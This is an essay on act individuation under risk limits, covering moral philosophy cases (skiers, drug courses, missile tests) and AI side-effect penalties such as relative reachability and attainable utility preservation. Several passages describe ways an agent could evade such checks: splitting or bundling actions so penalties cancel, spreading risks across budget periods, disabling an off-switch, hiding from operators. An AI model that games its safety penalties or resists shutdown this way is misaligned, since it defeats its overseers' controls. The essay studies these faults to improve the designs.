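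Ross's most vivid objection involves a grandfather who is about to give a child a glass of arsenic by mistake. He could instead give her water, or a glass of bleach that would injure her badly but not kill her. If he did not give her bleach, he would give her arsenic, so a minimalist who is also an actualist must hold that he ought to give her bleach. Gustafsson replies that the grandfather would still act wrongly by not giving her water, and that he avoids acting wrongly only if he gives her water. Gustafsson also blames actualism, since a maximalist who accepts it gets a similar result when the choices come one after another. This reply does not make the verdict on the bleach any more believable, and someone who consulted only that verdict would badly injure the child.

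Gustafsson's positive argument starts from the idea that an act ought to be done exactly when not doing it is wrong. A theory should then judge an act and its omission in the same way, which requires both to be in the same set of alternatives. Alternatives must exclude one another, and nothing else excludes both giving A and not giving A, so the set contains only those two. Maximalists have to explain why some acts are wrong by their outcomes and why others are wrong by their relation to maximal acts, which Gustafsson finds splintered. But Singh's case suggests that the second kind of explanation is sometimes correct, because she is permitted to give A only because she is permitted to give both.

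Minimalism is one of several ways to judge every act directly, and Nair shows that these ways differ more than philosophers had assumed. The table gives the verdicts on the professor when he can secure writing the review, assuming that an act is required exactly when omitting it is impermissible.

| Test for each act | Accept and write | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required if better than not doing it (Bentham) | required | forbidden | required |
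| Required if better than every act that excludes it (G. E. Moore) | required | optional | optional |
| Permissible if not worse than any act that excludes it (recent authors) | required | required and forbidden | required and forbidden |

All three tests violate closure. Moore's does best, because its requirements never conflict and everything a required act involves is at least permissible. Nair also uses it to correct the claim that every form of actualism can require an otherwise bad act. On Moore's test, the murderer has no duty to kill one person today, because the murderer could instead kill nobody on either day, which would have a better outcome.

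These views may all fail to guarantee that an agent has a right act to perform. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* (2019), Gustafsson argues that, on standard assumptions about free will and about what people would do, an agent can have finitely many alternatives, none of which would comply with act consequentialism if the agent performed it. The later paper treats such cases as equally troublesome for maximalists and minimalists.

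### Steps and whole plans

The views differ in whether a step gets a verdict of its own or takes one from a larger plan.

| View | Test for a step | Test for a whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Does it belong to a best plan that the agent could carry out? | Is it the best that the agent could do over a lifetime? |
| Actualism with omnism | How good is what would follow from it? | How good is the plan's own outcome? |
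| Securitism with maximalism | Does it belong to a best plan that the agent can now secure? | Is it the best that the agent can now secure? |
| Minimalism | Is it at least as good as not taking the step? | Is it at least as good as not carrying out the plan? |
| Combinative view | Does it belong to a best combination of acts? | Is the complete combination the best available? |

A permissible plan can contain an impermissible step if each step is judged separately, but not if the verdict on each step follows from the verdict on the plan. For example, when steps are judged separately, it can be true that the professor ought to accept and write the review but ought not to accept it.

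Even the top-down views do not guarantee the reverse, that a series of permissible steps adds up to a permissible plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Andy, who could play video games tonight and donate to charity tomorrow. Reading moral philosophy tonight and donating tomorrow would be equally good, but he would actually donate only if he read. Possibilists must allow him to play the games, because playing them is part of one of the best plans, even though he would then spend the money on more games.

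The same gap can appear without any weakness of character. Suppose Singh has two other drugs, C and D. Either would cure the patient alone, but together they are fatal. A maximalist permits giving C, because giving only C is one of the best maximal acts, and permits giving D for the same reason, but forbids giving both. If Singh gives the drugs one after the other, a fresh judgement after the first injection will forbid the second, because any course of action that includes it will now kill the patient. If she gives them simultaneously, only a verdict on the pair forbids it.

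## Risk limits set for each act and for acts taken together

Singh must not give both C and D because the two drugs interact. A risk limit can also allow each of two acts but forbid the pair, even when neither act changes the effects of the other. Suppose a rule forbids any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. The rule allows each of two independent acts with a 4% chance, but the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which exceeds the limit. It also allows each of a hundred independent acts with a 1% chance, although together they carry a 63% chance of at least one such death.

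### Two skiers and one bullet

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this arithmetic to argue against theories that forbid certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts their example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. Under such a theory, a bystander with a rifle should shoot a skier who means to kill, but must never shoot one who is causing the danger unknowingly. The bystander thinks each skier has the same probability *p* of being innocent, independently of the other.

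A theory that forbids killing innocent people needs a limit *t* on the acceptable chance of doing so. Forbidding any chance would rule out nearly everything, because almost any act might kill an innocent person, while forbidding only acts certain to kill one would rule out almost nothing. Suppose *t* is 5% and each skier independently has a 4% chance *p* of being innocent. The bystander may shoot either skier alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 2*p* − *p*², or 7.84%.

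A defender of the limit could reply that each shot need only be judged separately. Smith and Jackson then suppose that the bystander is skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That is a single act with a 7.84% risk, so the limit forbids it, even though it allows the bystander to kill the same two skiers with two bullets.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) states the principle that the limit violates. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. Philosophers call this kind of principle agglomeration. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like Singh's. In Huemer's example, Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is not appropriate if she also cuts the blue one, so the principle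 does not apply. It does apply to the skiers, because shooting one has no bearing on whether the other is innocent.

Huemer finds the reverse problem in theories that give one good absolute priority over others. Suppose a donor believes that a reasonable chance of a new artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has slightly less than the required chance of producing a masterpiece. By the donor's standard, each gift is a mistake when judged separately, but a single $20,000 gift to both artists is the best choice because their combined chance is high enough.

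### A separate limit for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson in 2008 that the limit protects individuals. It therefore applies to the risk of wronging each person, and risks to different people should not be added together. Each skier faces a 4% risk of wrongful death, not the combined 7.84%, so the bystander may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Their view also explains how criminal courts can be permissible even though they are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, since the risk to any particular innocent person is small.

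A limit on the risk to each person has trouble with harms that fall on people at random. Huemer sets the limit at 10% and gives a soldier in a just war three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The soldier could shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier could bomb a building where there is a 10% chance that all 500 occupants are civilians. Or a computer could pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. No resident of those cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the rule allows destroying the city, though it forbids shooting the man.

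The reply does not help when all the risks fall on one person. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a drug that might harm her. The drugs do not interact. If each carries a 4% risk and the limit is 5%, each drug is within the limit, but the full course carries an 11.5% risk and exceeds it. Counting the treatment as one act, or as three, would avoid the conflict, but Lee-Stronach points out that this would be ad hoc without an independent reason. Huemer grants that single-victim cases may be rarer than cases with many victims. They would be the normal case, though, for a software assistant that handles one person's affairs all day.

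### Counting choices

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney first uses stochastic dominance to try to show that the limit need not be arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have a ticket for a game this afternoon but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house then, and you cannot check. On an absolutist view, keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. With a 50% chance that you promised, the options compare as follows.

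| Chance of a result at least as good as | 5 | 20 | a kept promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Going to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting does at least as well in every column, so nobody could have a good reason to choose the game. If the chance of a promise is 49%, the game is more likely than painting to be worth at least 20 (51% against 49%), so painting no longer dominates. The 50% limit therefore follows from the reasoning. This limit is lax, and Tarsney concedes that dominance alone would not stop a judge from punishing someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Other principles could require more caution.

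Tarsney proposes that risk should determine the verdict only on simple options, and that the verdict on a compound option should follow from the verdicts on the simple options it contains. (Tarsney calls this Minimalism, but it differs from Bentham's view.) The number of simple options depends on how many outcomes the agent can control independently. The bystander controls whether the first skier dies and whether the second one dies, and so makes two choices even when carrying out both with a single bullet. Of all the replies, this comes closest to a rule that a designer could use, because it counts independently controlled outcomes rather than movements or commands.

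But if the bystander can only shoot both skiers or neither, that single choice carries the full combined risk. Whether the shot is permissible then depends on whether the bystander could have shot each skier separately. Tarsney accepts this as the least implausible solution. The result looks worse when there is a single patient. If a doctor can give or withhold each of a hundred doses, each with a 1% risk of harm, all hundred choices fall within the limit, but if the same doses come only as one infusion, the 63% risk exceeds even Tarsney's 50% limit.

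### Kinds of act and weights of reasons

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying probabilities by values to decide whether an act is right, and treats limits on risk as a version of the same method. Tenenbaum holds that moral rules apply mainly to intentional acts, and that a change in risk can change what kind of act someone is doing. Someone who drives a truck across farmland where children often play is seriously endangering them. At harvest time, when a strict rule keeps the children away, driving the same route is a different kind of act, and may even be a duty if the truck is carrying food to people in a famine.

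This could explain why a single dose is acceptable and a plan to give a hundred is not, since only the plan seriously endangers the patient. But a doctor who decides on each dose separately may never form the plan. The line between trivial and serious danger is also too vague for a program that has to allow or block a command, and Tenenbaum finds it plausible that a tiny reduction in risk can never make a forbidden act permissible.

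In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar defends multiplying a reason's weight by the probability that it applies, so a 1% chance of harming the patient counts a hundredth as much as certain harm. On this view, every risk counts, however small, and the doctor does not need to know whether the treatment is one act or a hundred.

But Lazar also holds that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk shows more disrespect. On that view, the grouping of acts matters again. Suppose a wrongful death weighs 100 if the act carried a 4% risk and 120 if it carried about 8%. With two separate shots, the expected weight is 4 for each skier, or 8 in total. If one bullet kills both skiers, each still has a 4% chance of being innocent, but each wrongful death now weighs 120, so the expected weight is 4.8 for each skier, or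 9.6 in total.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers say people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological Decision Theory*, shows that the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Two commanders with an absolute duty not to kill civilians want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings with equal probability, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101. Suppose both commanders ignore possibilities below 0.3%. Boris has to count the malfunction and may not test his missile. Doris has two possibilities of 0.2% each, so she ignores both and may test hers. Under this rule, someone who divides the possibilities finely enough can ignore a risk of any size.

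Lowering the cut-off when outcomes are divided more finely does not solve the problem. A third commander, Morris, has a missile whose chance of malfunctioning is just under 0.3%, so the rule ignores the malfunction and he may test it. Suppose a successful test also wins him one of a great many prizes. The chance of each successful outcome then falls below 0.3% too, and the rule ignores every possible outcome. A cut-off low enough to include the successful outcomes would also include the malfunction, so the offer of a prize would make the test forbidden.

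Barrington suggests adding up the risks from all the ways an act might violate the duty and judging the act by the total. Boris and Doris then get the same verdict. But the total still depends on what counts as one act. Two missile tests with a 0.2% risk each would pass a 0.3% limit if judged separately, but a single command that launched both would fail.

### A budget for the whole course of action

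A designer can avoid this by applying the limit to everything the agent does over some period. Under a 5% limit, an agent that has already taken a 4% risk has about 1% left. The running allowance that stopped the third push of the vase works the same way, except that it limits total distance instead of total probability.

The agent has to keep a record of the risks it has already taken. In Singh's case, a fresh judgement after the first injection was enough, because drug C had made drug D fatal. But if a 4% risk passes without harm, an agent with no record considers only the next 4% risk and allows it, and it could go on taking such risks indefinitely.

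Adding up the risks of each act never understates the total risk, whether or not the risks are independent, but it can overstate it. A hundred independent risks of 1% add up to 100%, but the true total is about 63%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding harm in each act and subtracting the product from 1 gives the exact total, as long as each chance takes account of what has happened so far. Neither method requires knowing the number of acts in advance.

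The designer must decide when the course of action begins and ends. A 5% budget that resets every day allows a 79% chance of harm over 30 independent days. An agent could get around the limit by spreading its acts over several days, much as it could get around a per-action limit by splitting them.

A budget can also make an agent much less useful. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, or one in 20,000 if the limit is 5%. A million convictions at that risk would still punish about 50 innocent people, so a budget for the whole system would shut it down. Separate budgets for each juror would be no better, since jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be 99% sure of guilt the next time. Tarsney similarly finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, simply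 because the second has used up more of a lifetime's allowance. That seems less troubling for a machine, whose designer wants to limit the harm it does and does not owe it equal treatment.

Sometimes every option exceeds the limit on total risk. Patrick Hawley, also replying to Smith and Jackson, proposed eliminating any option above the limit and then choosing among the rest. Lee-Stronach tests this rule on a hypothetical case of thirty patients who all need treatment. Each has a 90% chance of responding to drug A and a 10% chance of responding to drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. Giving everyone drug A has a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, so it exceeds even a 95% limit. Switching any patient to drug B makes harm more likely. A doctor who cared about each patient would give them all drug A, but Hawley's rule eliminates that option along with every other way of treating them.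 An agent with a strict limit therefore needs a fallback, such as taking the least risky option available.

### Limits that shrink as the steps multiply

A designer who wants to keep a separate check on each step can make the limit stricter as the number of steps grows. The justification is the union bound, a theorem which holds that the chance of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their separate chances:

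P(harm on at least one of N steps) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

If each of N steps has a risk of at most 5% divided by N, the total risk cannot exceed 5%. This holds whether or not the risks are independent, and assuming independence would let the designer raise the limit for each step only slightly.

| Number of steps | Limit per step from the union bound | Limit per step if the risks are independent |
|---|---|---|
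| 10 | 0.5% | 0.512% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.0513% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.00513% |

The bound is stricter than necessary when the same fault would cause all of the harm. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of having a faulty camera, and the fault would make every step dangerous. The total risk is 5% whether the robot takes one step or a hundred. But dividing a 5% limit evenly over a hundred steps allows only 0.05% per step, which would stop the robot from moving at all.

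The method also forbids some plans that a budget would allow. If one step out of a hundred carries a 0.1% risk and the others carry none, the total risk is far below 5%, but that step still exceeds its limit. For the same reason, bundling ten steps into one action makes it harder for the action to pass unless the designer gives it ten shares of the allowance.

Equal shares also require the designer to know the maximum number of steps in advance. If the number is unknown, the designer can give step *i* a limit of 5%/(*i*(*i*+1)). These limits never add up to more than 5%, but they fall quickly, from 2.5% at the first step to 0.045% at the tenth and 0.0005% at the hundredth. Such small risks are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a step's risk is below 0.005%, a tester would need about 60,000 independent trials with no failures.

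### Charging for expected harm

The remaining repair has no risk limit. Huemer recommends giving each wrong a finite weight *W* and assigning an act a penalty of *p* × *W* when its chance of committing that wrong is *p*. If a death has a weight of 1,000, a 4% risk of causing one gets a penalty of 40. The penalties can be added whether or not the risks are independent, and the designer does not need to know how many steps there will be. A patient can die only once, so the penalty for a second drug has to allow for the chance that the first has already killed her. Two drugs that each carry a 4% risk then get penalties of 40 and 38.4, which add up to the 78.4 for giving both at once.

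This accounting gives the same answer for split and bundled acts, provided the benefits add up in the same way. But it sets no limit on the risk. If each of a hundred acts brings a benefit of 11 and carries a 1% risk of killing a different person, and that risk counts as a harm of 10, all of them pass, and someone will probably die. Deciding how much harm a death counts as is also a moral judgement, and a designer who sets the figure too low will build an agent that takes too many risks.

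Some philosophers restore a ceiling on risk by capping the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the value of saving lives can never exceed 100 and the harm of killing an innocent person is 1,000, so no benefit can justify more than a 10% risk. However, this brings back the problem of the skiers. Suppose two acts each have a benefit close to 100 and an 8% risk of killing a different person. Each is worth doing on its own, since its expected harm is 80. Together they are not, because their expected harm is 160 and their combined benefit still cannot exceed 100. Lee-Stronach, who developed a theory of this kind with Lazar, says that it works only with a principled account of whether to judge single acts or sequences.

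Barrington objects that a cap also distorts choices near the top of the scale. If going to work will save five million lives, saving one more can count for less than a dollar. Barrington instead proposes filtering out acts with too much expected wrongdoing, whatever their benefits, and then choosing the remaining act with the highest expected value. A designer could apply the filter to the whole course of action, including risks already taken, so that splitting an act would not increase the total expected wrongdoing allowed.

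## Side-effect penalties when actions are split or bundled

A limit on expected wrongdoing covers only the wrongs that a designer has thought to define. Designers use side-effect penalties to discourage other harms. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned vases. These penalties usually depend on how much each action changes the world compared with doing nothing, so splitting or bundling actions can change the total penalty.

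### Baselines and reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines for such a penalty:

- The starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as a diner eating a dish of sushi.
- The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. It encourages offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work. An agent that has earned its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back, because without the agent the vase would have broken.
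- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

Under the inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the rescued vase at every step while the vase stays whole, so shorter steps raise the total penalty, as they did for the robot in the hazardous area. Under the stepwise baseline, it incurs the penalty only once, at the step when it rescues the vase.

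The simplest measure of departure from a baseline is whether the agent could still return to it. Any irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty of 1, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. With the stepwise baseline, the total penalty depends heavily on how the designer groups the actions. An agent that breaks a hundred vases receives a total penalty of 1 if it breaks them in a single action and 100 if it breaks them one at a time.

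Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here *s* is the actual state, *s′* is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose states differ only in whether each of two vases is whole, which gives four states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, and after breaking both it can reach one. The penalty is 2/4 for breaking the first vase, 1/4 for breaking the second, and 3/4 for breaking both at once. The total is the same either way because the set of states the agent can reach only shrinks. The totals can differ when an ability falls and then recovers.

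### Two versions of the attainable utility penalty

Attainable utility preservation measures impact as a change in how well the agent could achieve a range of goals other than its own. Alexander Turner proposed it in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). The agent considers a whole plan and penalizes each action in it by comparing two futures. In one, the agent carries out the plan up to and including that action, then waits until the plan's end, and in the other it stops just before the action and waits. For a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down, the comparisons are as follows.

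| Action | Future with the action | Future without it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | open, wait, wait | wait, wait, wait |
| Walk across | open, walk, wait | open, wait, wait |
| Sit down | open, walk, sit | open, walk, wait |

Let vₖ be the attainable utility of one goal, measured at the end of the plan, if the agent carries out the first *k* actions and then waits. The penalty for action *k* is |vₖ − vₖ₋₁|, summed over all goals, with more weight on goals with shorter descriptions. Turner divides this sum by the impact of a tiny reference action, making one paperclip, and by a number *N* that sets how much impact the agent may have. The agent's own utility lies between 0 and 1, so an action with a scaled penalty above 1 is never worth taking.

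Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a simpler version that an agent can learn by trial and error:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The designer divides the penalty by a scale, such as the sum of the no-op values Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a constant λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

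Both versions penalize gains in ability as well as losses. To explain why, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding from its operators would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

Researchers still use the per-action form. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions but still compares each action with a baseline action. It adjusts λ during use to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. If a designer measures that rate per decision, an agent that makes ten times as many decisions to do the same work may cause ten times as many undesirable outcomes without exceeding the limit.

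### Why splitting can only raise the 2018 penalty

Turner's post states that its formulation holds however finely the designer divides the actions. The worry behind this was that some divisions might make the penalty too lenient. Turner answers it with the triangle inequality, the rule that the absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values. For a plan of three actions and a single goal:

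|v₃ − v₀| = |(v₃ − v₂) + (v₂ − v₁) + (v₁ − v₀)| ≤ |v₃ − v₂| + |v₂ − v₁| + |v₁ − v₀|

The left side is the penalty for the plan as one action, and the right side is the total penalty for its three parts. The same relation holds for every goal, and so for the weighted sum. Making the paperclip is always a single action, so dividing by its impact doesn't change the result.

The proof works because the comparisons form a chain. In the table above, the future without each action is the same as the future with the action before it, and the agent measures all of these futures at the same moment. The post also suggests making a second comparison immediately after each action, to catch effects that fade before the plan ends, and using the larger result as the penalty. These immediate comparisons happen at different moments, so they do not form a chain and the proof does not cover them.

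The guarantee also covers only splitting actions, not bundling them. If hourly comparisons make the penalty strict enough, comparisons every second will be at least as strict, but the proof doesn't show that a penalty tested on one-second actions is strict enough for hour-long ones. Splitting can still change the verdict from allowed to forbidden, and an agent with very fine actions may be unable to do anything useful.

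### Cohen's objection

Michael Cohen pointed out in the comments on Turner's post that bundling actions can make the penalty less safe. Suppose a designer changes an agent so that it submits three actions at a time and then receives three observations. An agent with five possible actions now has 125 possible bundles. If the first action in a bundle dangerously lowers attainable utility and the third dangerously raises it, the two changes cancel.

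For example, suppose the attainable utility of some goal starts at 10 and is 4, 4 and 10 after the three actions, while doing nothing would leave it unchanged. Taken separately, the actions incur penalties of 6, 0 and 6, or 12 in total. A single bundle of all three incurs a penalty of |10 − 10| = 0. Bundling only the first two actions, or only the last two, still gives 12, because the penalty is still measured at a point where the value is 4. A bundle has zero penalty overall only if the changes cancel for every goal, which is unlikely to happen by accident. But an agent searching for low-penalty plans will find such bundles if they exist, and a larger action space contains more of them.

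Turner replied that the penalty should follow the whole path of the agent's behaviour. As a designer makes the actions finer, the total penalty should approach a limit, which a coarse description approximates poorly. Turner thought the usual ways of describing real actions were fine enough to avoid the problem.

Cohen agreed that the problem was easy to avoid but thought it exposed a gap in the argument that the penalty was safe. The size of the action space did not appear in that argument, yet the penalty was clearly unsafe when the space was large enough, so the argument had to contain a mistake. Cohen had once patched a similar mistake in an argument for a different design, then checked every assumption and found several more mistakes. Turner answered that neither the post nor the paper claimed the penalty was safe for very advanced AI, and agreed that the point needed more work. Cohen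 accepted this and described the comments as requests for the next version.

Cohen was right about the gap, since the triangle inequality sets no lower limit on the penalty for a bundle. Turner's appeal to a limit is sound when attainable utility changes smoothly. If attainable utility falls from 10 to 4 and then rises back to 10, the sizes of the changes add up to 12 however finely the designer divides the path, as long as one division comes at the lowest point. Mathematicians call this limit the total variation of the path.

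But the total penalty does not always approach a limit as actions are divided more finely. In his post, Turner expects most actions to change the agent's chance of being shut down at least minutely, which changes the attainable utility of every goal. If each action adds a penalty of 0.001 no matter how small the action is, a thousand actions add 1 and a million add 1,000. In another comment, Turner tentatively reported a reformulation that seemed to converge on the same total however the designer divided the actions.

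### Charging for the whole plan

A penalty could also be made independent of how actions are grouped by comparing only the whole plan with doing nothing. *Towards a New Impact Measure* rejects this approach because it is not dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent's later evaluations would conflict with its earlier ones.

With Cohen's numbers, the whole plan starts and ends with attainable utility at 10, so it incurs no penalty and the agent begins. After the first action the value is 4, and doing nothing would keep it there. The rest of the plan now incurs a penalty of 6. If finishing is worth less than that to the agent, it stops halfway and leaves the value at 4, its lowest point in the plan. When each action is penalized separately, the agent expects from the start that the last step will incur a penalty of 6.

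If the designer keeps the original comparison until the plan is over, the agent has no such reason to stop. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that such an agent, which chooses a policy for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same number of steps, is using the inaction baseline over that window. It has an incentive to offset its effects within the window, and it ignores effects that appear afterward.

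They think this may be a good compromise because some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. They note that the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

The agent does even worse with an absolute measure. Suppose the vase has a value of 1 if it survives and 0 if it breaks. Opening the door and then waiting changes the outcome from 1 to 0, and closing the door changes it back to 1. The careful agent, which closes the door, therefore gets a total penalty of 2, while the careless one gets 1. If "go out and close the door" is treated as a single action, the penalty is 0, which is sensible. But the arithmetic is the same as in Cohen's example, where 0 was the wrong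 answer. A penalty based only on the start and end of a bundle is the same whether the agent averted a danger or did harm and later made up for it.

Naiff and Goel would keep the window short because reversing a change made long ago can do serious harm if people have since made decisions that rely on it.

### How the later version misses delayed harm

Bundling actions makes the 2018 penalty more lenient, while splitting them can make the single-step penalty in *Conservative Agency* too lenient. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized for the breakage.

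Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to keep the vase whole. Without discounting, its attainable utility is 1 if the agent could still save the vase and 0 otherwise. The agent puts the vase on the belt and then walks away. At the second step, it could take the vase back instead of walking away, but after that step the belt carries the vase out of reach and over the edge.

| Behaviour | Value with the action | Value with the no-op | Charge |
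|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on the belt | 1, since the agent could take it back | 1, since the vase is not on the belt | 0 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0, since the belt carries the vase off anyway | 0 |
| Both, as one action | 0 | 1, since the vase is not on the belt after two no-ops | 1 |

When the behaviour is split into two actions, it incurs no penalty, although it destroys the vase. The first comparison is calculated as if the agent will protect the vase from the next step on, which it will not do. The second treats the loss of the vase as something that would have happened anyway. The value falls from 1 to 0 when the baseline moves between the two comparisons, so neither action is penalised for the loss. The triangle inequality does not prevent this, because the no-op value at the second step (0) is not the value after the first action (1).

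Turner and colleagues found the same fault in a case about shutdown. An agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so waiting and disabling the switch immediately have almost the same attainable utility. They calculate that the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would make it 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount factor of γ = 0.996. If the designer bundled the two steps into one action, doing nothing would mean shutdown, and the penalty for disabling the switch would be close to 250.

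### Comparing futures under continued inaction

Both groups of researchers fix this with inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows from a state if the agent does nothing more. The penalty then compares the future where the agent acts once and then waits with the one where it only waits.

Putting the vase on the belt and then waiting leads to a value of 0, while waiting throughout leads to 1, so putting it on the belt incurs a penalty of 1. Walking away incurs no penalty, because the vase is lost whether the agent walks or stands still. The total penalty is 1, the same as for the bundle, and it comes from the action that caused the harm.

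If all the rollouts end at the same moment, the comparisons form a chain again, and splitting can only raise the total. The 2018 penalty has this structure. Turner and colleagues' planning agents meet the condition because they continue every rollout to the same time step. If each rollout instead lasts a fixed number of steps from the action, such as five, the end points change with each action, and the guarantee no longer holds.

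A single end point also misses any harm that comes after it, so Krakovna and colleagues average over all later moments, giving the moment *k* steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. This makes the penalty depend slightly on how actions are grouped. Just after the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase can still be saved. That moment has a weight of 1 − γ, so the penalty for the first action is γ rather than 1. Walking away still adds no penalty. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty is therefore 0.99 for the split behaviour and 1 for the bundle.

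Rollouts also penalize plans that would be dangerous to abandon. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent can jump in such a rollout but cannot plan its landing. If the agent's attainable utility is 10 while it stands, 2 if it jumps and then does nothing, and 10 if it jumps and lands properly, the jump and the landing each incur a penalty of 8, but jumping and landing as a single action incurs none.

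Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rollout after an action could follow the agent's actual policy. The jump would then have no penalty, since the agent will land, but the landing would still have a penalty of 8, because the alternative at that point is to fall. The change also makes the total penalty depend on how the plan is split, because each action is penalized for the gap between where the plan will end and where the agent would be if it stopped before that action. If three actions lower attainable utility from 10 to 8, 6 and then 4, their penalties are 6, 4 and 2, or 12 in total. The same plan has a penalty of 6 as one action and 303 as a hundred equal steps. With inaction rollouts, the total is 6 in every case.

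### Dividing by what the agent could already do

The scaling in the later version is another reason the total penalty depends on how actions are grouped. It divides each penalty by the agent's attainable utility at that moment, and this divisor changes as the agent gains or loses ability.

Suppose the agent's penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches a certain place, with a discount of 0.9. Each step towards the place makes the goal 1/0.9 times as valuable as it would be if the agent stood still, so the penalty is 0.11 per step and 1.11 for ten separate steps. If the agent takes all ten steps as one action, the goal becomes 2.87 times as valuable as it would be if the agent stood still for ten steps, and the penalty is 1.87. If the agent walks away from the place, bundling the ten steps lowers the total penalty from 1.00 to 0.65.

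An agent can thus incur a smaller total penalty by gaining ability in small steps, although the penalty is supposed to discourage agents from accumulating ability. The 2018 version avoids this problem by dividing the penalty by the smallest paperclip impact that the agent has calculated so far. This divisor can fall but never rise, so gaining ability does not reduce the penalty for later actions.

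### Steering a car

Both versions depend on the no-op (doing nothing) being harmless. For an agent driving a car on a highway, doing nothing leads to a crash. Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the reachability paper, used this case in the comments on Turner's post to object to penalizing an agent as much for preventing an event as for causing it.

Suppose a crash would reduce attainable utility from 10 to 2, and a drive takes a hundred steering corrections, the last of which parks the car. If the car would crash after a single no-op, the single-step penalty is 8 for every correction, or 800 for the drive. With inaction rollouts, the penalty for starting the car is 8, because starting it and then doing nothing leads to a crash. The corrections before the last add no penalty, since the car would eventually crash if the agent stopped steering. Parking adds another 8, for a total of 16. Turner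 had suggested treating the whole trip as a single action, "start the self-driving car". A safe trip then has no penalty compared with leaving the car parked.

Krakovna thought this clever but listed several problems with it:

- With one charge for the whole trip, it is harder to work out which part of the behaviour caused a side effect.
- The comparison is now with never having started, so the agent also pays for the ways in which other people react to the car.
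- The designer may not know in advance when doing nothing will be dangerous, and so may not know which actions to bundle.

If the designer doesn't bundle the actions, the penalty for staying on the road grows with the harm a crash would do. If there are enough people beside the road, the penalty outweighs the reward for arriving, and the agent lets the car crash.

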